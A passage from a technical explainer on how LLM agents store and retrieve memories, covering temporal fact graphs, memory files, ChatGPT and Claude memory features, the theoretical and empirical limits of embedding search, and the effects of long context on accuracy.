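5. The model works out when each fact began or stopped being true and looks for related facts that the new one contradicts. The program gives a contradicted fact an end date equal to the start date of the new one.

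Every fact has four timestamps. Two record when the fact started and stopped being true in the world, and two record when the program created the record and when it marked the fact as no longer valid. *Facts*, a page in Zep's current documentation, shows how the model infers the dates. If a message of May 15, 2025 contains "Bob started working at Acme one week ago", the fact starts on May 8. If it contains only "Bob works at Acme", the fact starts on May 15. By the same rule, if a user mentions an allergy they have had since childhood but doesn't say when it began, the fact would start on the day of the message. Zep warns that the dates do not establish that a fact is true.

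For a new request, Zep runs a vector search, a BM25 keyword search and a search that follows links outward from nodes in the graph. It reranks the results and writes them into the prompt as text, each fact followed by its date range. The language model never receives the graph, so it has to detect from the dates that a range has ended.

Chhikara and colleagues also built a graph version of Mem0 that marked old relationships as invalid instead of deleting them. In the current version, links between memories affect only the ranking of search results.

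### Files that the model edits

Coding agents commonly store memories in a folder of text files. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads from the project folder a file called CLAUDE.md, which might list the build commands, the naming rules and the tests that fail at random. A person can write this file, and the agent can edit it with the same commands it uses on code. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* treats such files as one way to apply the principle that an agent manages its own memory, which MemGPT put into practice in 2023. Anthropic's API also has a memory tool that lets other agents work this way. Claude issues commands to view, create, edit or delete files in a memory folder, and the developer's program carries them out.

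Du describes a debugging assistant that has no such notes. Every Monday it works out the directory layout again, rereads the same introductory file, and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. A one-line note about the crash would prevent the last of these. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) compares stores of this kind to a shopping list, which makes the task easier by letting people recognize the items instead of recalling them, without enlarging their memory.

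The software can put a short file of notes in the prompt whole, so the file needs no embeddings or search. The model changes a fact by replacing a line, and the user can also open the file and correct it. Once the notes no longer fit in the prompt, the agent has to pick files by name or search them for words, and it can miss a note for the same reasons any search can.

### Timing, and training the writer

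A system can write memories during a conversation or afterwards. If the model saves a note before it replies, the note is available immediately, but the user waits longer. A background process doesn't delay the reply and can compare many conversations, but its memories may come too late for the next chat. *Choosing How to Remember* (2026) describes LangMem as the LangChain team's library for long-term memory. LangMem supports both approaches, with tools that an agent can call during a chat and a manager that extracts and merges memories in the background.

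Either way, a prompt that tells a model what to save relies on the developer's guess about what will be useful. With reinforcement learning, the model instead learns what to save by managing a store over many training tasks. A program scores the results, and training adjusts the weights to make the choices that led to high scores more likely. Du describes a 2026 system, Agentic Memory, that trains a model in three stages to use five tools: store, retrieve, update, summarize and discard. The trained model learned, for example, to summarize before its context was full.

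Training a model to write memories is difficult because the reward comes late. Writing down an allergy on Monday has no benefit until someone asks for a recipe, perhaps hundreds of steps later, and by then the model has made many other writes. A system called MemBuilder helps address this by rewarding intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Uni-Mem* (October 2026) also trains a memory manager for long tasks by reinforcement learning. After training, the weights are frozen again, so the model keeps taking notes in the same way even as the notes change.

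### What ChatGPT and Claude do

ChatGPT's first memory feature, released in April 2024, was a list of saved memories. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT wrote to the list only during a conversation and usually needed a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which goes through past chats and writes memories without being asked. A new version, which began to roll out in 2026, also rewrites memories as time passes. Once the trip is over, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

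Users can read and correct a summary of what the process has written. It does not keep every detail, and OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always remember. OpenAI has published little about how the system chooses which memories to include in a prompt, so it is unclear whether it uses vector search.

Until August 2026, the memory of Anthropic's Claude was a summary of the user's chats, refreshed every 24 hours and supplied to every new conversation outside a project. Claude now saves separate topics while the user is chatting, so if someone mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation already has the new date. The user can open, edit or delete each topic. Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026) dates the change to August 25. Anthropic does not specify whether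 every topic goes into every prompt.

Users on paid plans can also have Claude search their old conversations, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Anthropic describes these searches as retrieval-augmented generation, and they appear in the chat as tool calls with links to the original conversations. Claude can therefore find a detail that never became a topic, but only if something in the new chat prompts a search.

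The peanut allergy fits this design poorly because Claude does not save health topics by default. The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, the user sees a notice and can allow Claude to save sensitive topics. Claude does not save some information, such as government ID numbers and criminal history, even if the user asks.

With both Claude and ChatGPT, a memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. Deleting a conversation with Claude doesn't delete the topics that came from it, so the user has to delete those separately. OpenAI advises ChatGPT users who want to remove a fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and to check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps.

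## Why does vector search miss the right passage?

An agent can save the right note and still answer without it because the search returned other notes. Embedding models are trained to place related texts close together, but a passage closely related to a question may not help answer it, and a passage essential to the answer may have little in common with the question.

### Related passages that don't help

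Negation can make vector search miss the right passage. Suppose a recipe database includes noodles in peanut sauce and noodles in sesame sauce, and a user asks for noodles without peanuts. The request and the peanut recipe are both about noodles and peanuts, so an embedding model may well place the request closer to the peanut recipe than to the sesame one. The word "without" reverses the meaning of the request but barely changes its subject. Keyword search has the same problem, because BM25 only adds up scores for matching words and gives rarer words more weight, and "peanuts" is probably the rarest word in the request.

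Vector search has trouble with identifiers such as error codes because one embedding blends everything in a passage. If a support manual's pages on errors 4017 and 4071 describe the same product and give most of the same advice, their vectors will be nearly identical, and a question about 4017 can bring back either page. Keyword search avoids this because it matches the exact code.

Some questions need facts from several passages. Researchers call them multi-hop questions. Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant whether they can eat at the restaurant Sam recommended, and the store holds three notes that matter:

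- Sam recommended Lotus Garden.
- Lotus Garden fries everything in peanut oil.
- The user is allergic to peanuts.

The question resembles the note about Sam, but it shares almost nothing with the notes about the oil and the allergy. An agent that controls its own searches can look up Lotus Garden once it has found Sam's recommendation, and then look up peanuts. But every search has to work, and if each one succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three succeed only 51% of the time.

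Long, detailed queries are also difficult because a wrong passage can match almost every detail. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, built a test called ANDOR from 50,000 invented product descriptions. Each query lists seven to nine categories, such as colour, fabric and season, with several acceptable options in each, and a product is relevant only if it matches every category. The collection includes thousands of near misses, such as a garment with an acceptable colour, fabric and fit that suits the wrong occasion. To rank correct products above these, a search that uses a single vector per text has to detect one wrong detail among many right ones.

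### How many answers can one vector distinguish?

Better training might reduce all of these errors, but Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) argued in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that some would remain even with the best training, because vectors of a fixed length can produce only a limited number of different search results.

Their argument concerns a store of n passages and queries that each have exactly k relevant ones. There are (n choose k) possible sets of k passages. A fully general search would need, for each set, a query vector that ranks those k passages above all the others. The ranking should also hold by a clear gap, because a tiny gap would vanish with any small change to a text or any rounding of the numbers. Suppose all vectors have length 1. An embedding has margin m if, for some cut-off τ, every relevant passage has a cosine of at least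 τ + m with the query and every other passage has a cosine of at most τ − m. The number of dimensions d must then satisfy

d ≥ log(n choose k) / log(1 + 1/m)

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the available space:

1. Take two queries, A and B, with different sets of relevant passages. Some passage is relevant to A but not to B.
2. The cosine of that passage with A is at least τ + m, and its cosine with B is at most τ − m, so the two differ by at least 2m.
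3. The passage's vector has length 1, so its dot products with A and B can differ by 2m only if the vectors for A and B are at least 2m apart.
4. Draw a ball of radius m around every query vector. No two balls overlap, and all of them fit inside one ball of radius 1 + m.
5. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d, so the large ball has room for at most ((1 + m)/m)^d small ones, which is (1 + 1/m)^d.
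6. There has to be one query vector for each set, so (n choose k) is at most (1 + 1/m)^d. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

With a million passages and ten relevant ones per query, there are about 2.8 × 10^53 possible sets of relevant passages. The natural logarithm of that number is 123. For a margin m of 0.1, log(1 + 1/m) is the logarithm of 11, or 2.4. Dividing 123 by 2.4 gives 51.3, so the embeddings need at least 52 dimensions, though the proof doesn't show that 52 would be enough. Most embedding models have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so the formula alone doesn't rule them out in this case.

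Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit by experiment. They had an optimizer adjust the query and passage vectors directly, with access to the correct answers. No embedding model should do better than that, because a model also has to derive its vectors from text. With two relevant passages per query, they added passages until the optimizer could no longer find vectors that retrieved every pair correctly. They then fitted a cubic curve and extended it to the sizes of real embeddings. The extended curve puts the limit at about 500,000 passages for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096, while web search engines index billions of pages.

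### The LIMIT test

Weller and colleagues built a collection called LIMIT to test real models. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing just under 50 things the person likes. The 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes quokkas?", and each has exactly two correct profiles. All the correct answers come from 46 profiles, which form 1,035 different pairs, enough to give every query its own.

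The task is simple, but the best single-vector models struggled to get 20% of the correct profiles into their top 100. They still missed correct profiles when the collection was cut from 50,000 profiles to 46. On the smaller collection, E5-Mistral, a model with 4,096 dimensions, placed 30% of the correct profiles in its top 2 and 85% in its top 20. Picking 20 of the 46 at random would find 43% on average.

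BM25 scored close to perfect because each query contains the exact word the search has to find. To remove that advantage, Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the 46 profiles with synonyms, so that "glasses" became "spectacles". BM25's score fell by more than 89% and ended below those of most embedding models. The score of Qwen3 Embedding, a single-vector model, fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given them in one prompt with all 46 original profiles.

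LIMIT is deliberately hard because its queries pair the same few profiles in every possible way, whereas two queries in an ordinary search test rarely share a relevant passage. On Weller and colleagues' measure of this overlap, LIMIT scored 28, and none of the four ordinary tests they checked scored above 0.6. They expect real queries to become more like LIMIT's as people make more complicated search requests, such as "Moths or Insects or Arthropods of Guadeloupe", which comes from an existing test. A query that uses words like "or" can combine any documents into one answer.

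The models do fail on LIMIT, but this isn't good evidence for the geometric limit, because Weller and colleagues' optimizer fitted the 46-profile version in 12 dimensions, while the models they tested had at least 1,024. They acknowledge that this points to other weaknesses in the models.

A rough calculation leads to the same conclusion for the full collection. Suppose every item had its own random direction in 1,024 dimensions, and each profile's vector were the sum of its 48 items' directions, scaled to length 1. A query for one item would have a cosine of about 1/√48, or 0.14, with a correct profile. Its cosines with the other profiles would scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.03. On average, a few dozen of the 50,000 wrong profiles would outrank a given correct one by chance, so the correct one would make the top 100 more than nine times out of ten, which is better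 than every single-vector model in the test.

In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for other causes. Some items in LIMIT are close in meaning, such as iced tea and black tea, so a search for one can return people who like the other. Replacing the items with dissimilar one-token nouns raised recall@10 only from about 1% to 3%. Training the models further on LIMIT-like data raised it to about 40%. S and colleagues conclude that recall is low mainly because the models have seldom been trained on documents that are long lists of unrelated items, and because the similarity they learned doesn't match the task.

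Weller and colleagues had less success fixing the problem with training. Their model, trained on similar profiles with different items, reached only 2.8% recall@10, which they took as evidence that unfamiliar data was not the cause. The set-ups differ enough that the numbers don't contradict each other, and even 40% is poor for such an easy task. In the experiments by S and colleagues, the extra training also reduced the models' recall@100 on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web search questions, by more than 40%.

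### Does the number of dimensions matter?

The first version of the paper by Weller and colleagues used a theorem without a margin. It relied on sign rank, the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant passage can have a positive score and every other passage a negative one, however close to zero the scores are. Sign rank can be arbitrarily high, so for any number of dimensions there is a pattern of relevance that the vectors cannot reproduce. But if each query has at most k relevant passages, the sign rank is at most 2k + 1, no matter how many passages there are. Mathematicians have known of a bound that depends only on k since 1985. S and colleagues pointed out that five dimensions are therefore enough for LIMIT. In the revised paper, Weller and colleagues describe the sign-rank proof as correct but weaker, and use the margin theorem instead.

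A simple construction shows why so few dimensions can be enough. Give each passage a whole number t and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). Let the query's vector hold the coefficients of a polynomial, so that its dot product with a passage is the value of the polynomial at that passage's number. For a query whose relevant passages are numbers 1 and 3, use

p(t) = 0.5 − (t − 1)² × (t − 3)²

This gives 0.5 for passages 1 and 3, −0.5 for passage 2 and −8.5 for passage 4. The same method works for any two passages, because the product of squares is zero for those two and at least 1 for every other whole number. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients, so five dimensions are enough for k = 2, and 2k + 1 are enough for any k.

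The weakness appears when the vectors are scaled to length 1. The last entry in the vector for passage 50,000 is 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10^18, so scaling shrinks a gap of 0.5 to almost nothing. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that a construction with 2k + 1 dimensions guarantees a margin of more than (2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4). For 50,000 passages and k = 2, that is 7 × 10^−21, which is far smaller than the rounding error of about 10^−16 for numbers near 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. A better arrangement in five dimensions might have a larger margin, but Weller and colleagues' formula caps it at about 0.015. A few dimensions are therefore enough in theory, but no search engine could rely on such vectors.

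Even with unlimited dimensions, the margin cannot be much larger than 1/(2√k), which is about 0.16 for k = 10. Bangachev and colleagues proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k × log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin of that order. The packing argument gives a weaker minimum because it considers only the query vectors, while their improved version also uses combinations of passage vectors.

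The proof that so few dimensions are enough avoids constructing the query vectors. If the cut-off τ is zero and the sign of every irrelevant passage's vector is flipped, a query vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. So it is enough to find low-dimensional passage vectors for which these averages stay long enough. A random projection can produce them, because it can reduce a large set of vectors to fewer dimensions while roughly preserving their lengths.

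The formula grows very slowly with the size of the store. For k = 10, k × log(n/k) is 115 for a million passages and 253 for a trillion. It grows much faster with the number of relevant passages, reaching 921 for a million passages and k = 100. These figures show only proportions, because each must be multiplied by a constant, and the constants in the proof are too large to guide practical sizes. But they help explain how vectors with about 1,000 dimensions can be used to search billions of items. They also suggest that questions with a few relevant passages are much less likely to reach the limit than questions with hundreds.

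Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the experiment behind the cubic curve. Weller and colleagues had optimized their vectors with InfoNCE, a training rule that rewards a relevant passage for scoring higher than all the others. With that rule, the required dimension again grew with the number of passages. When Bangachev and colleagues used the sigmoid loss, another common rule that treats each pair of query and passage as a separate yes-or-no decision, the required dimension stayed close to the theoretical minimum of five and hardly grew. The predicted breaking points of 500,000 or 4 million passages therefore depend on the training rule and are not inherent to vectors. Neither experiment used text, so a model trained with the sigmoid loss would not necessarily be better at real searches.

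Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, measured the effect of dimension in models trained on text. They trained 13 networks of between 4 million and 1 billion parameters, each with several embedding sizes. Their error measure depends on how clearly a model picks out the relevant passage from 256 random ones, and a lower error is better. For each network, the error closely followed

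error = A / D^α + δ

where D is the number of dimensions, and A, α and δ are constants fitted to the results. In one network of 109 million parameters, A was 96.4, α was 1.33 and δ was 0.342 on a set of web search questions. The formula gives that network an error of 0.72 with 64 dimensions, 0.40 with 256, 0.35 with 1,024 and 0.34 with 4,096. Across the networks, most of the improvement came before 256 dimensions, and there was little beyond 1,024. A larger network usually helped more than longer vectors. One with 29 million parameters and 8,192 dimensions did worse than one with 41 million parameters and 256.

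More dimensions usually helped on legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which were unlike the training data, but the results were erratic, and some networks got worse. The scaling law also describes an easy task, because random passages are seldom near misses like those in ANDOR. It shows that longer vectors add little to ordinary web search, but this may not hold for complicated requests.

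### Finding the right vector for a question

Vector search needs both good passage vectors and a good query encoder, the network that turns a question into a vector close to those of the right passages. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) measured the passage vectors and the query encoder separately on 20 collections. These were LIMIT, 12 collections from BRIGHT (a benchmark of questions that need reasoning) and seven from BEIR (a varied benchmark).

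They first embedded the passages and kept those vectors fixed. For each question, they used the known answers to search for a query vector whose dot product with every relevant passage was higher than with any irrelevant one. The recall of the best vector they found was a lower bound on what the stored vectors would allow with an ideal query encoder. They then compared it with the recall of real query encoders, counting only as many top results as the question had relevant passages.

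The stored vectors allowed recall of at least 95% on 17 of the 20 collections, even when they came from DistilBERT, a small model with 768 dimensions. The main exception was a collection of COVID-19 papers in which a typical question had hundreds of relevant passages. This fits the theory, in which the required dimension grows quickly with k.

Actual query encoders fell far short of this. After further training on questions from each of the 20 collections, Qwen3-Embedding-4B exceeded 50% recall on new questions in only three. On LIMIT, it learned all 700 training queries perfectly but found only 6.8% of the correct profiles for new ones, although every correct profile had appeared in its training. Its average recall on BRIGHT was 98% for the training questions and 25% for new ones.

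The gap is partly a result of the method. The 95% comes from vectors that Wikum and colleagues computed separately for each question using the known answers, and it counts any correct ranking, however small the margin. In a space of 768 dimensions, a vector that picks out two or three chosen passages will usually exist. The estimate therefore shows that a good search is geometrically possible, but not that any encoder could work out the right vector from the words of the question. The BRIGHT collections also had only 53 to 135 training questions each, but lack of data can't be the whole explanation. On a collection of financial questions with 5,500 training examples, further training lowered the recall of Qwen3-Embedding-4B from 46% to 36%.

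Wikum and colleagues also proved that a query encoder can exist and still be extremely hard to learn. In their invented task, a query is a set of keywords, and each document has a binary code. Each digit of the right code for a query depends on whether the query contains an odd or even number of words from a hidden list. Changing a single word, as between "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket", can therefore completely change which documents are correct. A small neural network can compute the code perfectly, but a learner that receives only limited-precision averages over the training data needs a number of averages that grows exponentially with the vocabulary to do better than chance.

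Under certain conditions, the usual way of training neural networks counts as learning from averages. A program that examines individual examples can avoid the difficulty and recover the hidden lists quickly by solving linear equations. Real questions are also much less arbitrary than those in the proof. The proof shows that ordinary training can fail to find a good encoder even when one exists, but not that this is why current encoders fail.

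### Several vectors per text

Multi-vector models avoid squeezing a text into one vector. They keep a vector for every token, usually a shorter one. To score a passage, the program finds the best match for each query vector among the passage's vectors and averages the results:

score = (1/|Q|) × Σ over q in Q of [ max over p in P of (q · p) ]

Here Q is the set of |Q| query vectors and P is the set of passage vectors. For the query "Who likes quokkas?", the vector for "quokkas" can match the same word in a profile no matter how many other items the profile lists. When a single vector represents the whole profile, each of the 48 items has only a small share of the total.

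Until recently, it was an open question whether this makes multi-vector models more expressive or only larger. A single vector with as many numbers as the whole set might have been able to reproduce every score. Jayaram (2026) proved in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* that it cannot. For passages with up to m vectors each, there are cases in which single vectors need at least (ε² × m)^(c/ε) dimensions to match all the scores to within an error of ε, where c is a constant. The exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks, but each passage in those cases has at most 2m² numbers in total.

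A search engine needs only the right order, though, not the exact scores. Agarwal and colleagues showed that ordinary single vectors can rank the passages in Jayaram's example perfectly with a modest number of dimensions. They then found a different family of examples that are much harder for single vectors to rank. Each query has m conditions, and a document can satisfy each condition in any of 4m² ways, as when a shopper requires a colour and a fabric but accepts several of each. To rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one, single vectors need a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of multi-vector embeddings grows only in proportion to m⁶. Even for two conditions, the construction uses about 770 million vectors per document, so the result describes how size grows as requests become more complicated but gives no practical sizes.

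ANDOR puts the same kind of request into ordinary language, and the difference also appears there in practice. Jina Embeddings v4 can produce either one vector or many from the same network. After Agarwal and colleagues trained both outputs together, the multi-vector output found about twice as many correct products in the top 2 as the single vector did, and 62% more in the top 100. The two outputs share a network, but the multi-vector output needs more storage. It has 128 numbers per token, so a 100-token description takes 12,800 numbers, against 2,048 for the single vector.

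Multi-vector models also degrade less as a store grows. S and colleagues added a million unrelated web passages to a collection of scientific abstracts, and recall@10 fell by roughly 20% for single-vector embeddings. A larger store gives irrelevant passages more chances to score highly by accident. This is a concern for agent memories that only add notes, such as the current version of Mem0. In a simplified mathematical model by S and colleagues, a random wrong document was far less likely to outrank the right one with multiple vectors, especially for long documents.

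The evidence so far suggests that multiple vectors help most when a query has to match particular details. In tests by Wikum and colleagues, GTE-ModernColBERT, a trained multi-vector model, found 99.8% of the correct profiles for new LIMIT queries. But Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which uses one vector per text, beat it on 16 of the 20 collections. The Qwen model is much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using multiple vectors. It still suggests that a stronger network may help more than extra vectors on questions that need reasoning.

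### What hybrid search and reranking repair

Hybrid search corrects mistakes that only keyword search or only vector search makes, such as when vector search confuses error 4017 with error 4071. Neither method helps much when a passage shares neither words nor subject with the question. In tests by Wikum and colleagues on the BRIGHT collections, recall never exceeded 21% for BM25, a keyword method, or 24% for the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B without further training.

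Reciprocal rank fusion can also push a good passage down. A passage ranked 40th in both lists scores 2/100, or 0.020, which places it above one ranked first by keyword search but missing from the vector results. If only keyword search finds the right page, dozens of mediocre matches may rank above it in the merged list. Developers therefore often keep a long merged list and pass it to a reranker.

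A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect a "without", a wrong digit in an error code, or the one category that a product doesn't match. Gemini's perfect score on the 46 profiles shows how easy LIMIT becomes for a model that compares the texts directly. But on the full LIMIT collection, the top 100 results of a single-vector model leave out more than 80% of the correct profiles, so even a perfect reranker would miss them. Reranking also doesn't solve multi-hop questions, because the note about peanut oil looks irrelevant to a question about Sam's recommendation even when a strong model compares the two. Those questions need either further searches or a reader that has all the notes at once.

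Retrieving more passages raises the chance of including the right one. A reranker can then choose five from 100 candidates. Without one, the program has to rely on the original order or send everything to the language model. With chunks of 300 tokens, 100 candidates add 30,000 tokens to the prompt, most of them irrelevant to the question.

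## What happens when retrieved text fills the context window?

Retrieved chunks that don't answer the question are either harmless padding or distractors, which are passages on the same subject that could be mistaken for an answer. As the extra text builds up, accuracy tends to fall and cost rises, a combination known as context bloat.

### How many passages to retrieve

The number of retrieved passages, k, affects accuracy in two opposite ways:

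accuracy(k) = r(k) × a(k) + (1 − r(k)) × b(k)

Here r(k) is the share of questions for which the k passages include the evidence, a(k) is the reader's accuracy on those questions, and b(k) is its accuracy on the rest, where it has to rely on its weights. Raising k raises r but tends to lower a. Suppose five passages include the evidence for 70% of questions, and the reader gets 90% of those and 20% of the others right. Its overall accuracy is 69%. If 50 passages include the evidence for 90% of questions, but the extra text lowers the reader's accuracy to 75% on those and 15% on the others, overall accuracy is still 69%, with ten times as much text to read.

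Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, measured this trade-off on questions people had typed into Google, using a retriever that searched Wikipedia. Recall kept rising as they retrieved more passages, but the language models' accuracy levelled off much earlier. Going from 20 passages to 50 added about 1.5 percentage points to GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy and 1 point to Claude-1.3's.

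A small k is also limiting, because a retriever that returns k items cannot supply more than k separate facts, as Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) point out in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*. If Sam has recommended twelve restaurants in twelve different chats, a search that returns five notes can't produce the full list, however good its ranking.

### Lost in the middle

The best-known experiment by Liu and colleagues kept the evidence in the prompt and changed only its position. They took 2,655 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. For each question they added the passages that a retriever ranked as most relevant among those without the answer, so the distractors were hard ones. They then moved the right passage through the list. With 20 passages, a prompt of about 3,000 tokens, accuracy was as follows:

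| Position of the right passage | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Claude-1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| Right passage alone | 88.3% | 76.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo lost 22 points when the right passage moved from first place to tenth, and ended up slightly below its score with no passages at all. Claude-1.3 lost at most 4 points, so the effect varied widely between models even in 2023. Distractors hurt both models even when the right passage was in the best position among 20. Compared with seeing that passage alone, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 12.5 points lower and Claude-1.3 scored 16 points lower.

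A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with four times the context window had nearly identical scores at every position. Putting the question both before and after the text raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's worst result from 45.6% to 100% on a simpler task, in which the model had to look up one of 300 random codes. But it changed little on the Wikipedia questions.

Later tests found other patterns. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally did best with text near the end, and often handled facts in the middle better than facts at the start. Some developers took the original result as a reason to cut the middle out of long inputs. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that this does not follow, because a passage that a model uses poorly may still be the only one with the answer.

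Position may also matter less in a working RAG system than in these tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cuconasu and colleagues in which position had only a marginal effect under practical conditions. A real search returns strong distractors along with the right passage, and a poor position weakens the influence of both.

### Context rot

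Two years after that experiment, context windows had grown to a million tokens, and models could almost always find a single odd sentence in a very long text. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether this ability extended to less artificial inputs in 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chroma sells a vector database, so it had a commercial interest in finding weaknesses in long contexts, but it released its code.

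In one test, models had to find the best writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. The answer, to write every week, was hidden in a long collection of essays or papers. Four distractors were also written, such as a college professor's tip to write every day, or advice from a high school classmate. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as the input got longer. The position of the answer made no notable difference in the basic version of the test, so length and distractors can cause errors even when models use the middle of the input as well as the rest.

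When they failed, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find an answer, while the GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. The first failure is much safer in a medical assistant, but a test that counts only correct answers scores both as zero.

Chroma also used LongMemEval, a set of questions about a user's past chats. Each of 306 questions was tested with both the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better on the short version. Reasoning before answering helped on both but didn't close the gap. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although it gave both.

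### How much of the effect remains in 2026

For simple questions, the position effect has almost disappeared in large models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 20-passage experiment with 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the difference between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. Two points is about ten questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The difference was still 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

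Li and colleagues used random passages as distractors, which are easier to rule out than passages a retriever has chosen for their similarity to the question. The easier distractors explain some of the improvement but probably not most of it, because Liu and colleagues had also tried random passages. Every model's accuracy rose, but the 2023 models still did worse when the answer was in certain positions.

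These results also count against a strong reading of *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), which derives the effect mathematically from the transformer, the standard design of language models. In this analysis, text near the end of the input has the most influence on an untrained transformer's output, text at the start has some, and text in the middle has very little. The paper calls the effect a structural inevitability and found that the dip in the middle deepened over the first 100 steps of training. But 100 steps is a tiny fraction of a full training run, and the paper suggests that training aimed at the middle of the context might overcome the bias. The large models that Li and colleagues tested have mostly overcome it on this task.

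Harder tests still show large losses in accuracy. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of thousands of tokens of other text. When that text was 64,000 tokens of other problems and their worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems at the end and 8% of those in the middle. Of four newer models, three scored within 4 percentage points as well on problems in the middle as on those at the end, and the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 32 points lower.

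When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, even in inputs of 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 100% to 68% at that length, but scored 96% when Zhang and colleagues left the problem in the middle and added a copy at the end. Each figure comes from only 50 problems. The models seem more confused about which of many problems to solve than unable to use text in the middle. RAG systems mostly avoid this difficulty by putting the user's request after the retrieved passages, but an agent working through a long log may have an instruction buried among many similar ones.

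In a popular test called MRCR v2, which requires more than a simple lookup, the model reads a long conversation in which the user makes the same request several times, say for a poem about rain, and has to reproduce one particular reply, such as the fifth. With eight such replies in a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% in early 2026, according to R&D World, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 18.5%. In September 2026 the software developer Simon Willison reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-reply test at lengths between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million.

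Finding a passage is easier than reasoning over everything in the window. In the GraphWalks test, the prompt lists the links of a network, and the model must work out which points are reachable from a given start. Agentpedia reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 when the list filled 256,000 tokens and 79.4 when it filled a million. A longer list also describes a larger network, which takes more steps to search, so the drop isn't purely an effect of length. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5 at reasoning over long contexts. A good score on a lookup test is therefore weak evidence that a model can answer questions that combine many passages.

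### Missing evidence and misused evidence

A RAG system can give a wrong answer because the evidence never reached the prompt or because the model had it and misused it. Better search can fix only the first problem. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed models' answers separately for sufficient contexts, which contained enough information to answer the question, and insufficient ones. Large models usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. When it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Smaller models often failed even with sufficient context.

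The last two rows of the table above allow a similar separation. With no passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from its weights. With only the right passage, it answered 88.3% correctly, so it failed on nearly 12% even with perfect retrieval.

Newer models still make such errors on questions about past chats. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small and cheap model, exactly the evidence it needed for 306 LongMemEval questions. The grader marked 36 of its answers wrong, again about 12%, though nine of these were correct answers in a format the grader rejected. In 16 others, the model used outdated or incomplete facts, a problem the next section covers.

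Fan and colleagues also classified failures from MemoryArena, a test in which agents carry out tasks over several sessions. They examined 200 failures in each of three kinds of task. The necessary fact was missing from the context in 22.5% of failures in shopping, 25.5% in web search and 11% in travel planning. Language models labelled the failures, so these figures are rough, but perfect retrieval would probably not have prevented most of the failures.

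Reasoning before answering helps models avoid misusing retrieved evidence. Li and colleagues looked at 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with its reasoning mode on. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting passages in 25 of them, and in 18 it had cited relevant passages but missed the most relevant one. They found no clear cause for the other 22.

### When the passage contradicts the weights

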